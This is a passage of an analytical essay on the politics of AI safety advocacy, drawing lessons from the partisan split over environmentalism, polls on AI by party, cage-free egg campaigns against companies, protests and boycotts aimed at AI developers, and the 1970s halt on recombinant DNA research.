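In 1970 the House voted 374 to 1 and the Senate 73 to 0 for the Clean Air Act, which set national limits on air pollution. President Nixon, a Republican, signed it and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency the same year. Karol (2018) notes in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* that critics have called Nixon's support opportunistic. If they are right, Nixon thought environmental protection was popular with voters.

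Karol tracks the split using the ratings that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Democrats scored higher on average from the start, but most members had mixed records in 1969 and 1970. The gap between the parties grew gradually from the late 1970s, and by 2015 most members were near one end of the scale or the other. Republicans had meanwhile come to represent more places that depend on oil, mining and farming. To test whether this explained the change, Karol looked at states with one senator from each party. These pairs represented the same voters, yet they were about as far apart as Democrats and Republicans in the whole Senate.

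Voters divided over the environment later than politicians did. Jeffrey Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, written for AI Impacts, uses a survey that has run since the 1970s. At first, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. That gap closed during the 1980s as support rose in both parties, then reopened in the 1990s as Republican support fell.

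In the late 1980s and early 1990s, climate change was still an issue for both parties. The Senate unanimously ratified a treaty to protect the ozone layer under Reagan, and in 1992 it approved the United Nations climate convention without recording how each senator voted. In 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The bill passed the House 219 to 212 but did not pass the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, passed with no Republican votes.

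*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) collects Gallup polls that show Republicans and Democrats moving apart. In 1997, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 42% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said so, which means most of the new gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republican agreement fell sharply only after Barack Obama's election, to 29% in 2010. Republicans moved earlier on other questions. The gap between the parties over whether the news exaggerated global warming grew from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004.

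### Companies, politicians and environmentalists

Fossil fuel companies had an obvious motive to divide people over climate. In 1989 several of them joined manufacturers in founding the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks published work by scientists who doubted the case for action. Dunlap and colleagues write that after 2008, groups funded by wealthy conservatives such as Charles and David Koch helped turn the anger of Tea Party protesters against climate legislation.

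Researchers disagree about how much the misinformation campaign changed voters' minds. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula see relatively little evidence that it directly reached or influenced the public. They think Republicans were largely reacting against Democrats. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage. It found that doubt about climate science, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages cause the doubt, and concluded that people do take cues from the party they oppose.

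Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reached a compatible result by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but it had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the news should not have mattered so much more for climate change than for evolution.

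None of this clears the fossil fuel companies. They could have influenced voters indirectly by supplying Republican politicians and commentators with doubts to repeat.

Heninger blames the companies and think tanks more than environmentalists, but he thinks environmentalists could have prevented the split. They worked closely with Al Gore, a Democratic congressman who became vice president, and did not look for a Republican equivalent. Heninger's main evidence that the split was avoidable is that it didn't happen in every country. In a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant gap between left and right over climate, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other.

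*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, written as if for an academic conference, recommends rejecting Heninger's full report. The reviewer found almost no support in it for the claim that Republicans and conservative think tanks were still open to an alliance in the early 1990s, and complained that Heninger seemed to think the movement could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore." The reviewer instead argues that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, that both were strong enough to win over a major party, and that the conflict became acute when politicians proposed laws that would seriously cut the companies' profits.

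The international evidence fits this explanation fairly well. The seven countries without a gap are Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and only Britain produces much oil or gas. Karol's dates also count against Heninger's emphasis on Gore. The League of Conservation Voters endorsed Jimmy Carter for president in 1980, and the Sierra Club endorsed Walter Mondale in 1984, several years before most people had heard of global warming. Oil and gas donors were already giving 62% of their money to Republicans in 1990, when banks divided theirs about equally between the parties. Environmentalists probably made the split worse, but it is doubtful they could have prevented it.

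If costly proposals are what turn an industry and then a party against a cause, AI safety may be popular in both parties only until it comes close to getting an expensive policy adopted.

### Heninger's advice to other movements

In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (AI Impacts, 2024), Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or the climate movement in the 1980s, when most of the public had not made up its mind. He warns that he is drawing on one case and that much of his advice is opinion, though some of the advice is better supported than the rest.

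He recommends working on local issues, where it is often unclear what each national party would want. Political scientists have found that American city politics is less partisan than national politics, so the support for this recommendation goes beyond one movement's history. Opposition to data centres is one such local issue. An organiser in Howell Township, Michigan, told a local newspaper that opponents there ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers, according to Understanding AI. But most of the speakers at the township's hearing talked about water, and protecting the water supply does nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

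Heninger also advises activists to be open about uncertainty and to keep facts separate from values. Experiments suggest that people lose little or no trust in someone who gives a range instead of a single number. The advice about values is a judgement, but climate politics illustrates it well. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said environmentalists should "ride the global warming issue" because saving energy was right even if the theory was wrong. Conservatives who heard this had some reason to suspect that the science was being used to justify a policy. AI safety advocates who want tighter control of technology companies for other reasons could raise the same suspicion.

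His warning against flawed bills relies on two defeats. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It covered energy rather than carbon, exempted favoured industries, and passed the House by only 219 to 213 before the Senate dropped it. In December 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of rich countries but not poor ones, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against any such treaty. Overall opinion hardly changed between surveys taken before and after the Kyoto debate, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration and strong Republicans away from it. This is decent evidence that a prominent fight divides people by party, but it doesn't show that a better treaty would have divided them less.

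Heninger thinks it is most important to build alliances with both parties and not to give up on a party that has begun to turn hostile. He suggests that Gore could have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* with a Republican such as John McCain, who had sponsored a climate bill. Merkley and Stecula's findings give this some indirect support, since a Republican messenger would not have signaled to Republican viewers that the cause belonged to their opponents. We can only guess whether enough Republicans would have agreed.

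The warning about mission creep, the gradual addition of goals beyond the original one, has the weakest historical support. Environmental groups now take liberal positions on many other subjects, and Heninger argues that this drives away people who agree with them about pollution but not about abortion. This is plausible, but the reviewer points out that Heninger's own report couldn't establish how closely the groups were tied to other progressive causes when the split began. They may have taken up those causes because Republicans had already left.

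The reviewer also questions whether partisanship was so bad for the climate cause. Without Gore, who came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, perhaps neither party would have tried to do much about climate change. The Inflation Reduction Act shows what a partisan cause can win when its party governs, and also how insecure such a win can be. A Republican Congress ended or cut short many of the law's tax credits in 2025.

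### Whether AI safety can afford a second cause

In 2026 some AI safety advocates turned the warning about mission creep into a rule that the movement should not take up a second cause. They imagine an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then spends her spare time arguing online about housing policy. Her opinions on housing may be right, but people will wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The movement's members can't avoid politics, since they ask governments to regulate rich companies and negotiate with rivals, but they can keep quiet about immigration, the Middle East and feminism. On this view, voicing an opinion on an unrelated issue loses the whole movement some potential supporters and gains it nothing.

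Their opponents say that keeping the left at a distance has done more harm. People on the left already want to regulate AI and distrust the companies that build it. The opponents argue that if AI safety advocates had shared that distrust, they might have been slower to take jobs at those companies. One version of this argument is that human extinction would most likely begin with AI giving a few people dictatorial power, so the left's concern about concentrated power is part of the same cause.

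There are good arguments against allying AI safety with the left. Many people on the left think AI is mostly hype, which is a poor basis for an alliance against AI that is too powerful. Republicans hold the presidency, and some of them are worried about AI, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A researcher's posts about housing bring AI safety no allies, so the movement would lose very little by giving them up, but a joint campaign with a union over AI in the workplace brings members, money and an organisation, and is still about AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI that acts against human intentions, so a movement that refused to discuss jobs would turn away most of its potential members.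 Bishops and feminists both supported the nuclear freeze, which took no position on abortion. AI safety could similarly work with unions on shared demands without endorsing the rest of their programme. This is harder when the ally also endorses candidates, because opponents will judge the coalition by that ally's politics.

### Polls on AI by party

American voters had not divided by party over the dangers of AI when pollsters asked in 2025 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in June 2025. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) gives results from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation:

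| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Action by Congress on loss of control | 87% | 82% |
| No building of AI until people can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |

The small gaps between the parties mean more than the high totals, because few people will say they oppose an off switch and the questions mentioned no drawbacks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which doesn't campaign on AI, also found little difference between the parties. About two thirds of the 1,330 citizens it surveyed thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* contrasts this with party gaps of 65 to 76 points on almost every other issue. That contrast must be exaggerated, since the gaps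 over climate in the Gallup polls peaked at 53 points.

The parties disagree more about whom to trust. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about Washington as new. The obvious explanation is that a Republican is now president. If so, Republican trust could fall again under a Democrat. Republicans' low trust in the EU is a more lasting problem for campaigners who want a treaty, because a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate and some reliance on foreign inspectors.

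Opinion of AI companies has quickly become partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an annual poll on corporate reputations, Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024. By May 2026, Republicans had become more favourable and hardly any Democrats had a good opinion of them. Campaigns that attack the companies may therefore appeal increasingly to Democrats rather than Republicans, even if both want safety tests.

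All these polls predate the November 2026 elections, and a small gap between the parties now does little to prevent a large one later. The gap over whether global warming had begun grew from 4 points in 1997 to 34 by 2008. Climate change is clear evidence against the general claim that a danger to everyone will not divide people by party. Public opinion on AI may still be at the stage that opinion on climate had reached before the Kyoto Protocol.

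### A coalition from Steve Bannon to the unions

The broadest alliance so far is behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, protecting human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The signatories include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

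The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, helped to coordinate the declaration. Getting these people to sign one document is an achievement. But signing it commits nobody to campaign for anything in particular, and with 34 principles, each signatory can care about a different one. The nuclear freeze movement, by contrast, held its coalition together with a single demand.

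The groups that press politicians tend to align with the left or the right. Humans First organises conservatives. Gold counts Guardrails Action among progressive groups, although *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that a political fund with a similar name was opposing candidates of both parties. The data centre bill that Senator Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. It gives opponents of data centres and people who fear superintelligence a common demand, but its sponsors are two of the best-known figures on the American left. Merkley and Stecula's evidence suggests that the sponsors' prominence could itself make Republicans warier of the cause.

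Even the left and the AI safety movement don't always cooperate. Understanding AI describes a London protest that PauseAI held jointly with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and disliked what he called "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. But rivalry in an election need not prevent cooperation in Congress. Foushee, who won narrowly, later joined Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, in introducing a bill to tax AI companies and create jobs for people they displace, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* (2026).

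AI companies have not chosen a party as clearly as oil companies did. The industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, spent its largest sums up to the summer of 2026 on two former Democratic members of Congress, but it also supported Republicans. Democrats are divided as well. Casar wants them to refuse the industry's money, while party consultants were privately advising candidates in close races to avoid discussing AI regulation, according to a report relayed by Common Dreams. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, are sponsors of the bill to block state AI laws. More than 130 groups opposed it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

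Since the elections, however, regulation has begun to look more like a Democratic project. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes a letter asking the Democratic leaders of Congress to give committee chairs only to members who support binding AI rules and refuse the industry's money. Its organisers included the progressive group Demand Progress and Encode, the youth group that Leicht holds up as a model. They had a practical reason to write only to Democrats, who will choose the chairs in January, just as environmentalists had good reasons to work with the party that welcomed them. A week later, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group was preparing for the 2028 presidential election.

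Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI is one attempt to avoid repeating that history. His background in the Tea Party, which helped to defeat climate legislation, lets him approach Republicans as one of their own. A few organisations of this kind would probably do more to keep Republicans involved than further statements that AI endangers everyone.

### Whether there is time for a long effort

Some people take a different lesson from climate, which is to build institutions that can last for decades. The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises AI safety advocates to set up organisations that can draft policy and earn the trust of politicians and journalists, even before anyone agrees on which policies to adopt. It credits such groups with many of the well-designed details of the Inflation Reduction Act. It also recommends pursuing modest early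 victories and using hopeful messages.

This advice conflicts with the claim that AI safety has years rather than decades. The first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement 36 years later, in 2015. Much of the progress in between came from technology. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared, and few voters would have accepted a switch to clean energy at the 1975 price. The essay concedes that AI will probably move faster than climate change and that safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI. It still assumes the really serious risks are some way off. For someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, that assumption is wrong and a patient strategy built on it would take too long.

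The advice about organisations still applies if the deadline is shorter. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to little change relative to the size of the problem. It cites the writer Roman Krznaric's explanation that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. The paper argues that AI safety already has the ideas, and that the Hugging Face breach gave it something like a crisis, but that it does not yet have a broad enough movement.

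American environmentalism also moved fast at first. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Nixon signed the Clean Air Act that December. The preparation had taken much longer. The Sierra Club was already 78 years old, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed the public about pesticides eight years earlier. The law passed quickly partly because both parties wanted credit for it. A cause that only one party supports usually has to wait until that party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, which Democrats can't do before January 2029. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI systems may arrive sooner will need Republican votes or President Trump's signature to get a federal law passed in time.

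## Campaigns against companies over farmed animals

Advocates for farmed animals have pressed companies directly for about two decades, mostly through small professional groups. Their best-known demand is an end to battery cages, which are so crowded that a laying hen can't flap her wings. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, counts more than 2,750 companies that have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These campaigns show what pressure on companies can achieve where governments are slow. They also test the claim that AI safety is at a disadvantage because its useful demands keep changing and nobody can measure its progress.

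### How a cage-free campaign works

Campaigners start by choosing a company that buys many eggs. According to Fortune (2015), the average American would eat about 258 eggs that year, while the caterer Aramark would buy 230 million. Changing Aramark's policy therefore does as much as persuading nearly 900,000 people to give up caged eggs. A company's policy can also cover every country in which it buys eggs, whereas a law may only move caged production across a border.

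Campaigners next make a private request to the company. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, describes a meeting at which a negotiator from The Humane League, an American animal protection group, met executives of the French supermarket chain Carrefour to ask for a switch to cage-free suppliers. If Carrefour refused, the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition, would launch an aggressive campaign against it with the French group L214. A Humane League speaker at EA Global (2018), a conference for effective altruists, also described holding talks first and campaigning only if they fail.

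A public campaign links a company's name to something its customers already dislike. Campaigners do this mostly through petitions, protests and news stories, but they can also apply pressure from within the business. Coefficient Giving describes groups that filed shareholder resolutions, approached companies' sustainability staff and worked with investors who worried about social and environmental risks. If the company sells to other businesses or institutions, campaigners can approach those too, because losing a university catering contract worth millions of dollars hurts the company more than losing an individual diner.

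The campaign ends when the company publishes a pledge with a date. Campaigners then show the pledge to the company's competitors, who find it harder to claim that the change is impossible. In the United States, pledges soon covered about 225 million hens, or 70% of the non-organic flock, up from less than 5%. Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the money through $3 million in grants, warned that much or all of this success may have been inevitable after the early pledges. That supports the campaigners' belief in momentum, but it also means that the later campaigns may have achieved little that would not have happened anyway.

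Someone then has to check that companies keep their promises. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) put Hershey and Danone in a "Hall of Fame" and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which had removed their pledges, in a "Hall of Shame". Campaigners can also use the law. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society of the United States, asked the financial regulator to investigate McDonald's for being slow to keep a promise about pregnant pigs, and says some progress followed.

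### What the pledges achieved

By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024. The Open Wing Alliance, which ran the campaigns, calculated this figure itself and gave a small restaurant chain the same weight as a large supermarket chain. The figure covers only 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. Most companies had set a 2025 deadline. Walmart, Kroger and Target were among those that backed away from their pledges as it approached, and Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* confirms that Kroger missed it. Open Philanthropy (2025) counted more than 1,400 companies that had fully switched to cage-free eggs, about half of those that had pledged. The charity Compassion in World Farming surveyed 852 pledges and found that companies were on average 85%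 of the way to cage-free, up from 75% in 2023, according to MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025*.

The number of hens in cages is better evidence, because neither campaigners nor retailers produce the American count. In the decade to 2025, the cage-free share of hens rose from about 13% to 45% in the United States, from 44% to 62% in Europe and from 50% to 82% in Britain. Vesper (2026), a commodity data company, used government figures to put the American cage-free flock at a record 150.7 million in August 2026, almost 48% of the total, but thought the market looked saturated. The early pledges had covered 70% of the non-organic flock, well above what companies have delivered.

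Laws account for some of the increase. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs, and that the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012. Open Philanthropy accepts that state laws may be the main reason Walmart, Kroger and other companies that have been slow to switch sell as many cage-free eggs as they do. The effects of laws and company campaigns are hard to separate, since advocates pursued both, and a company that has already switched has less reason to fight a ban.

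The companies that broke their promises blamed weak demand, high prices and bird flu. Open Philanthropy responds that a dozen cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Chicago, Target's cheapest cage-free eggs cost $1.70 more than its cheapest caged eggs. In Michigan, where the law forbids caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. This suggests that retailers charged more for cage-free eggs because some shoppers would pay it, rather than to cover a higher cost.

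Retailers could break their promises because the pledges were rarely enforceable. In 2016 Target said it would switch by 2025 "pending available supply", and it later called this a goal. A commenter on the article explained that such a statement is not normally a contract, since the company gets nothing in exchange for it, and that a court would probably find "available" too vague. Campaigners therefore have to rely on the threat of another campaign to enforce a pledge, where they could rely on a court to enforce a law.

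The farmed animal movement became more effective after replacing its main ask with a stronger one. Around 2012 the Humane Society had lost hope of a cage-free industry and backed a bill that would have moved hens into larger cages. The pork industry feared any federal law on farmed animals and helped to defeat it. Advocates then turned to companies and asked for no cages at all. Wayne Hsiung, an activist who at first opposed the cage-free campaigns, later called them probably the most successful in the movement's history for their influence on the industry.

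That is some evidence against the claimed difference, but AI safety may have to change its demands every year or two, whereas the cage-free demand then stayed the same for a decade. Paid negotiators also did much of the work, so there was no mass membership to feel betrayed, which fits Leicht's preference for small groups. The case favours the sceptics on measurement, because the method relies heavily on a result that people can count, such as the number of hens in cages, and AI safety has no equivalent.

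### The argument for copying the method

In June 2024 Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, introduced The Midas Project on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The group would run such campaigns against AI companies. He argued that competition was forcing even cautious developers to cut corners, and that consumers thought the risks were serious but had no obvious way to act on this when choosing an AI product. In his view, regulation would be the best remedy, but it was coming too slowly and nobody yet knew which rules would help most. In the meantime, public pressure could make companies compete over safety as food companies had competed over hen welfare.

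Johnston also cited the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops, which he thought had gone too far, as proof that activists can hold back a profitable technology. These campaigns show that public pressure can be powerful, but they mainly tried to stop a technology, while he wanted companies to adopt better practices one at a time. His case for the method therefore depends mostly on the egg campaigns.

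Johnston's first target was Cognition, a start-up worth $2 billion that made a coding agent called Devin. Cognition had published no safety policy and didn't answer his emails. He asked it to publish a policy based on testing for dangerous capabilities, as nearly all the leading developers had. One commenter objected that Cognition built its product on other companies' models, and that the greater danger lay inside the companies training those models. Johnston largely agreed, but said a new group had to begin with a company too small to ignore it. Animal advocates had similarly persuaded local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's. Starting small is sensible for a movement with decades to work, but Johnston conceded that AI safety has less time and would need to move to larger targets quickly.

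Another commenter doubted that campaigns could influence companies that sell to businesses. Johnston replied that caterers had been among the animal movement's best targets, and that food manufacturers had made 586 commitments. The commenter conceded this point. They had also suggested putting pressure on AI companies through employees, regulators and investors, which still seems like good advice because a skilled researcher can leave for a competitor much more easily than an AI company can replace her.

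Cage-free campaigns usually divide the work between negotiators and groups that apply public pressure. Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal charity Anima International, calls them the "good cop" and the "bad cop". He thinks each has blind spots, and that a commitment means nothing if the company doesn't follow through. A company that has agreed to change may need practical help, so Humane World for Animals introduces buyers to cage-free farmers and trains farmers to make the switch.

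Many AI safety researchers work with or for AI companies, so they could negotiate as good cops. But a negotiator has to be able to tell the company what will end the campaign. Animal groups made this easier by agreeing on common standards, such as the Better Chicken Commitment for birds raised for meat. AI campaigners have no such agreement, so a developer that published the policy Johnston wanted would still face protests from PauseAI, which wants development to stop.

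### Pressure on Google DeepMind and OpenAI

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind nevertheless used something close to the cage-free method, because it held a company to its own promise. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), Google promised to test its models rigorously, to consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the process. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Google published a short report in April and a fuller one at the end of that month.

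PauseAI then held its biggest protest up to that time, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its British members emailed their members of parliament. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter that August. The signatories asked the company to clarify its commitments and give a timetable for future safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

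Sixty lawmakers is an impressive number for a small volunteer group. But the safety reports came out before the protest, so the protest can't have caused them, and Google answered the letter by defending its record. Critics of the campaign also pointed out that Meta and xAI disclosed less than Google. PauseAI UK had a practical reason to choose DeepMind, which is the only leading developer headquartered in Britain. Still, if campaigners pursue only companies that break promises, companies are safest if they promise nothing. Johnston's choice of Cognition avoided this problem.

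Customers put more visible pressure on OpenAI in 2026. In January, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel ChatGPT. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign originally objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to the company's government contracts. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. QuitGPT claimed that the deal permitted "killer robots and mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2026).

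The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app then rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. OpenAI's chief executive defended the Pentagon contract by saying it contained "technical safeguards", according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

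The boycott shows that many people will act against an AI company over a harm that hasn't happened. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) classed the episode as a hazard because nobody had reported any actual harm. But a 295% rise in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left for good, which depends on the usual number of uninstalls and on how many people came back. QuitGPT also combined several grievances, so OpenAI couldn't end the boycott by signing a single pledge. Many of those who left switched to Anthropic's Claude. That rewards a company for refusing a contract, the sort of competition Johnston hoped for, but it moves money from one frontier developer to another without slowing either.

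OpenAI has also responded to critics by subpoenaing non-profit groups, according to the show notes to Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. They include The Midas Project, which had investigated the company. Legal bills are a serious threat to such a small group. On its page at Manifund, where projects seek grants, Johnston reported having about $50,000 and said he would consider closing the project or changing its strategy if there were no signs of clear impact.

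### Why eggs were easier

Switching to cage-free eggs cost companies little, yet many retailers still broke their promises to do it. This suggests that AI companies might agree to publish a test result but would resist delaying a profitable model for months. Campaigners should also expect companies to backslide somewhat on any commitment they make, as happened with the safety policies that AI developers later weakened.

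Thousands of companies buy eggs, so animal welfare campaigners could practise on small ones, learn from their failures and use each pledge to press the next company. AI safety campaigners can concentrate on the handful of companies that train the most capable models, but they have few easy first victories available, and one company's refusal gives all the others an excuse to refuse too.

AI companies are at least as exposed to consumer pressure as companies that buy eggs. People can cancel a well-known product like ChatGPT in a minute, and business customers can threaten to move large contracts. Campaigners may find it harder to use investors. The founders of Google and Meta control most of the votes in their companies, so a shareholder resolution can embarrass management but can't pass without the founders' support. Anthropic now has public shareholders, though American rules have generally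 required them to hold shares for at least a year before filing a resolution.

### An AI ask in the form of a cage-free pledge

A typical cage-free pledge would read: "By the end of 2025 we will buy only cage-free eggs for all our American shops, and we will publish our progress every year." An AI company could make a similar promise: "From January 2028 we will not release a new frontier model or use it inside the company until an independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities and published the results. We will publish a list of these models every three months."

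The part of the pledge about public releases is strong because it has a date, every developer could sign the same text, and anyone can check whether a new product came with a report. People noticed almost immediately that Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. The pledge also omits the phrase "as appropriate", which gave Google a way out, as "pending available supply" did for Target.

The word "frontier" is harder to define in advance. What counted as a cage didn't change between 2016 and 2025, but a threshold of computing power could go out of date, as Leicht's example did. Campaigners could let an independent body update the definition, although companies would then be promising to obey rules they hadn't seen. The word "tested" is also a problem. A hen outside a cage has received the benefit that campaigners wanted for her, but a model can pass every test and still be dangerous, so companies could keep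 the pledge without making anyone much safer.

Outsiders would have the most trouble checking the promise about internal use. Auditors can compare a retailer's claims with its egg purchases, and the government counts hens every month, but nobody outside an AI company can tell from its products which models its staff are using. Even this pledge would have allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, because testing a model requires running it. The pledge would need a clause about security during testing, as well as evaluators with access to the company's records.

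Partial success is also worth less in AI safety than in campaigns for farmed animals. Walmart, Kroger and five other companies fell short of their pledges but still spared more than 30 million hens from cages, and each of those hens benefits whatever happens to the rest. If all but one of the leading AI developers kept a safety pledge, the last one could still build a system that escapes human control.

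## Scientists and employees who restrain their own field

In the 1970s, biologists warned about their own experiments and stopped doing some of them for several months. Their example counts against sceptics who say that AI safety is unlike other movements, and its members unlikely to restrain themselves, because many of the people who warn about AI build it, fund it or work for companies that do. The sceptics' contrast does hold for some movements, since the people who campaigned against battery cages did not own egg farms.

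### The halt on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA in the right form copies it along with its own genes. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, urged Berg to stop the work in case the bacteria spread a cancer-causing gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, relates that Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering and gave up the experiment. Berg later agreed to hold off too, because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe.

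Other researchers went ahead. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had made bacteria copy genes from other species, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy asked Berg for help. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

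The letter had eleven signers, including Cohen and Boyer, whose technique had caused the worry. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee on the subject.

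About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. By then the scientists were mostly discussing how to resume the experiments safely. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the halt, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The meeting decided, though not unanimously, that research should continue under strict rules.

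The NIH issued guidelines based on these discussions in mid-1976. The guidelines required a set level of containment for each type of experiment. At the lowest level, researchers followed ordinary laboratory practice, while at the highest they worked behind airlocks and showered before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers soon found that the dangers were small, and the NIH loosened the rules. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

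### Why the halt held

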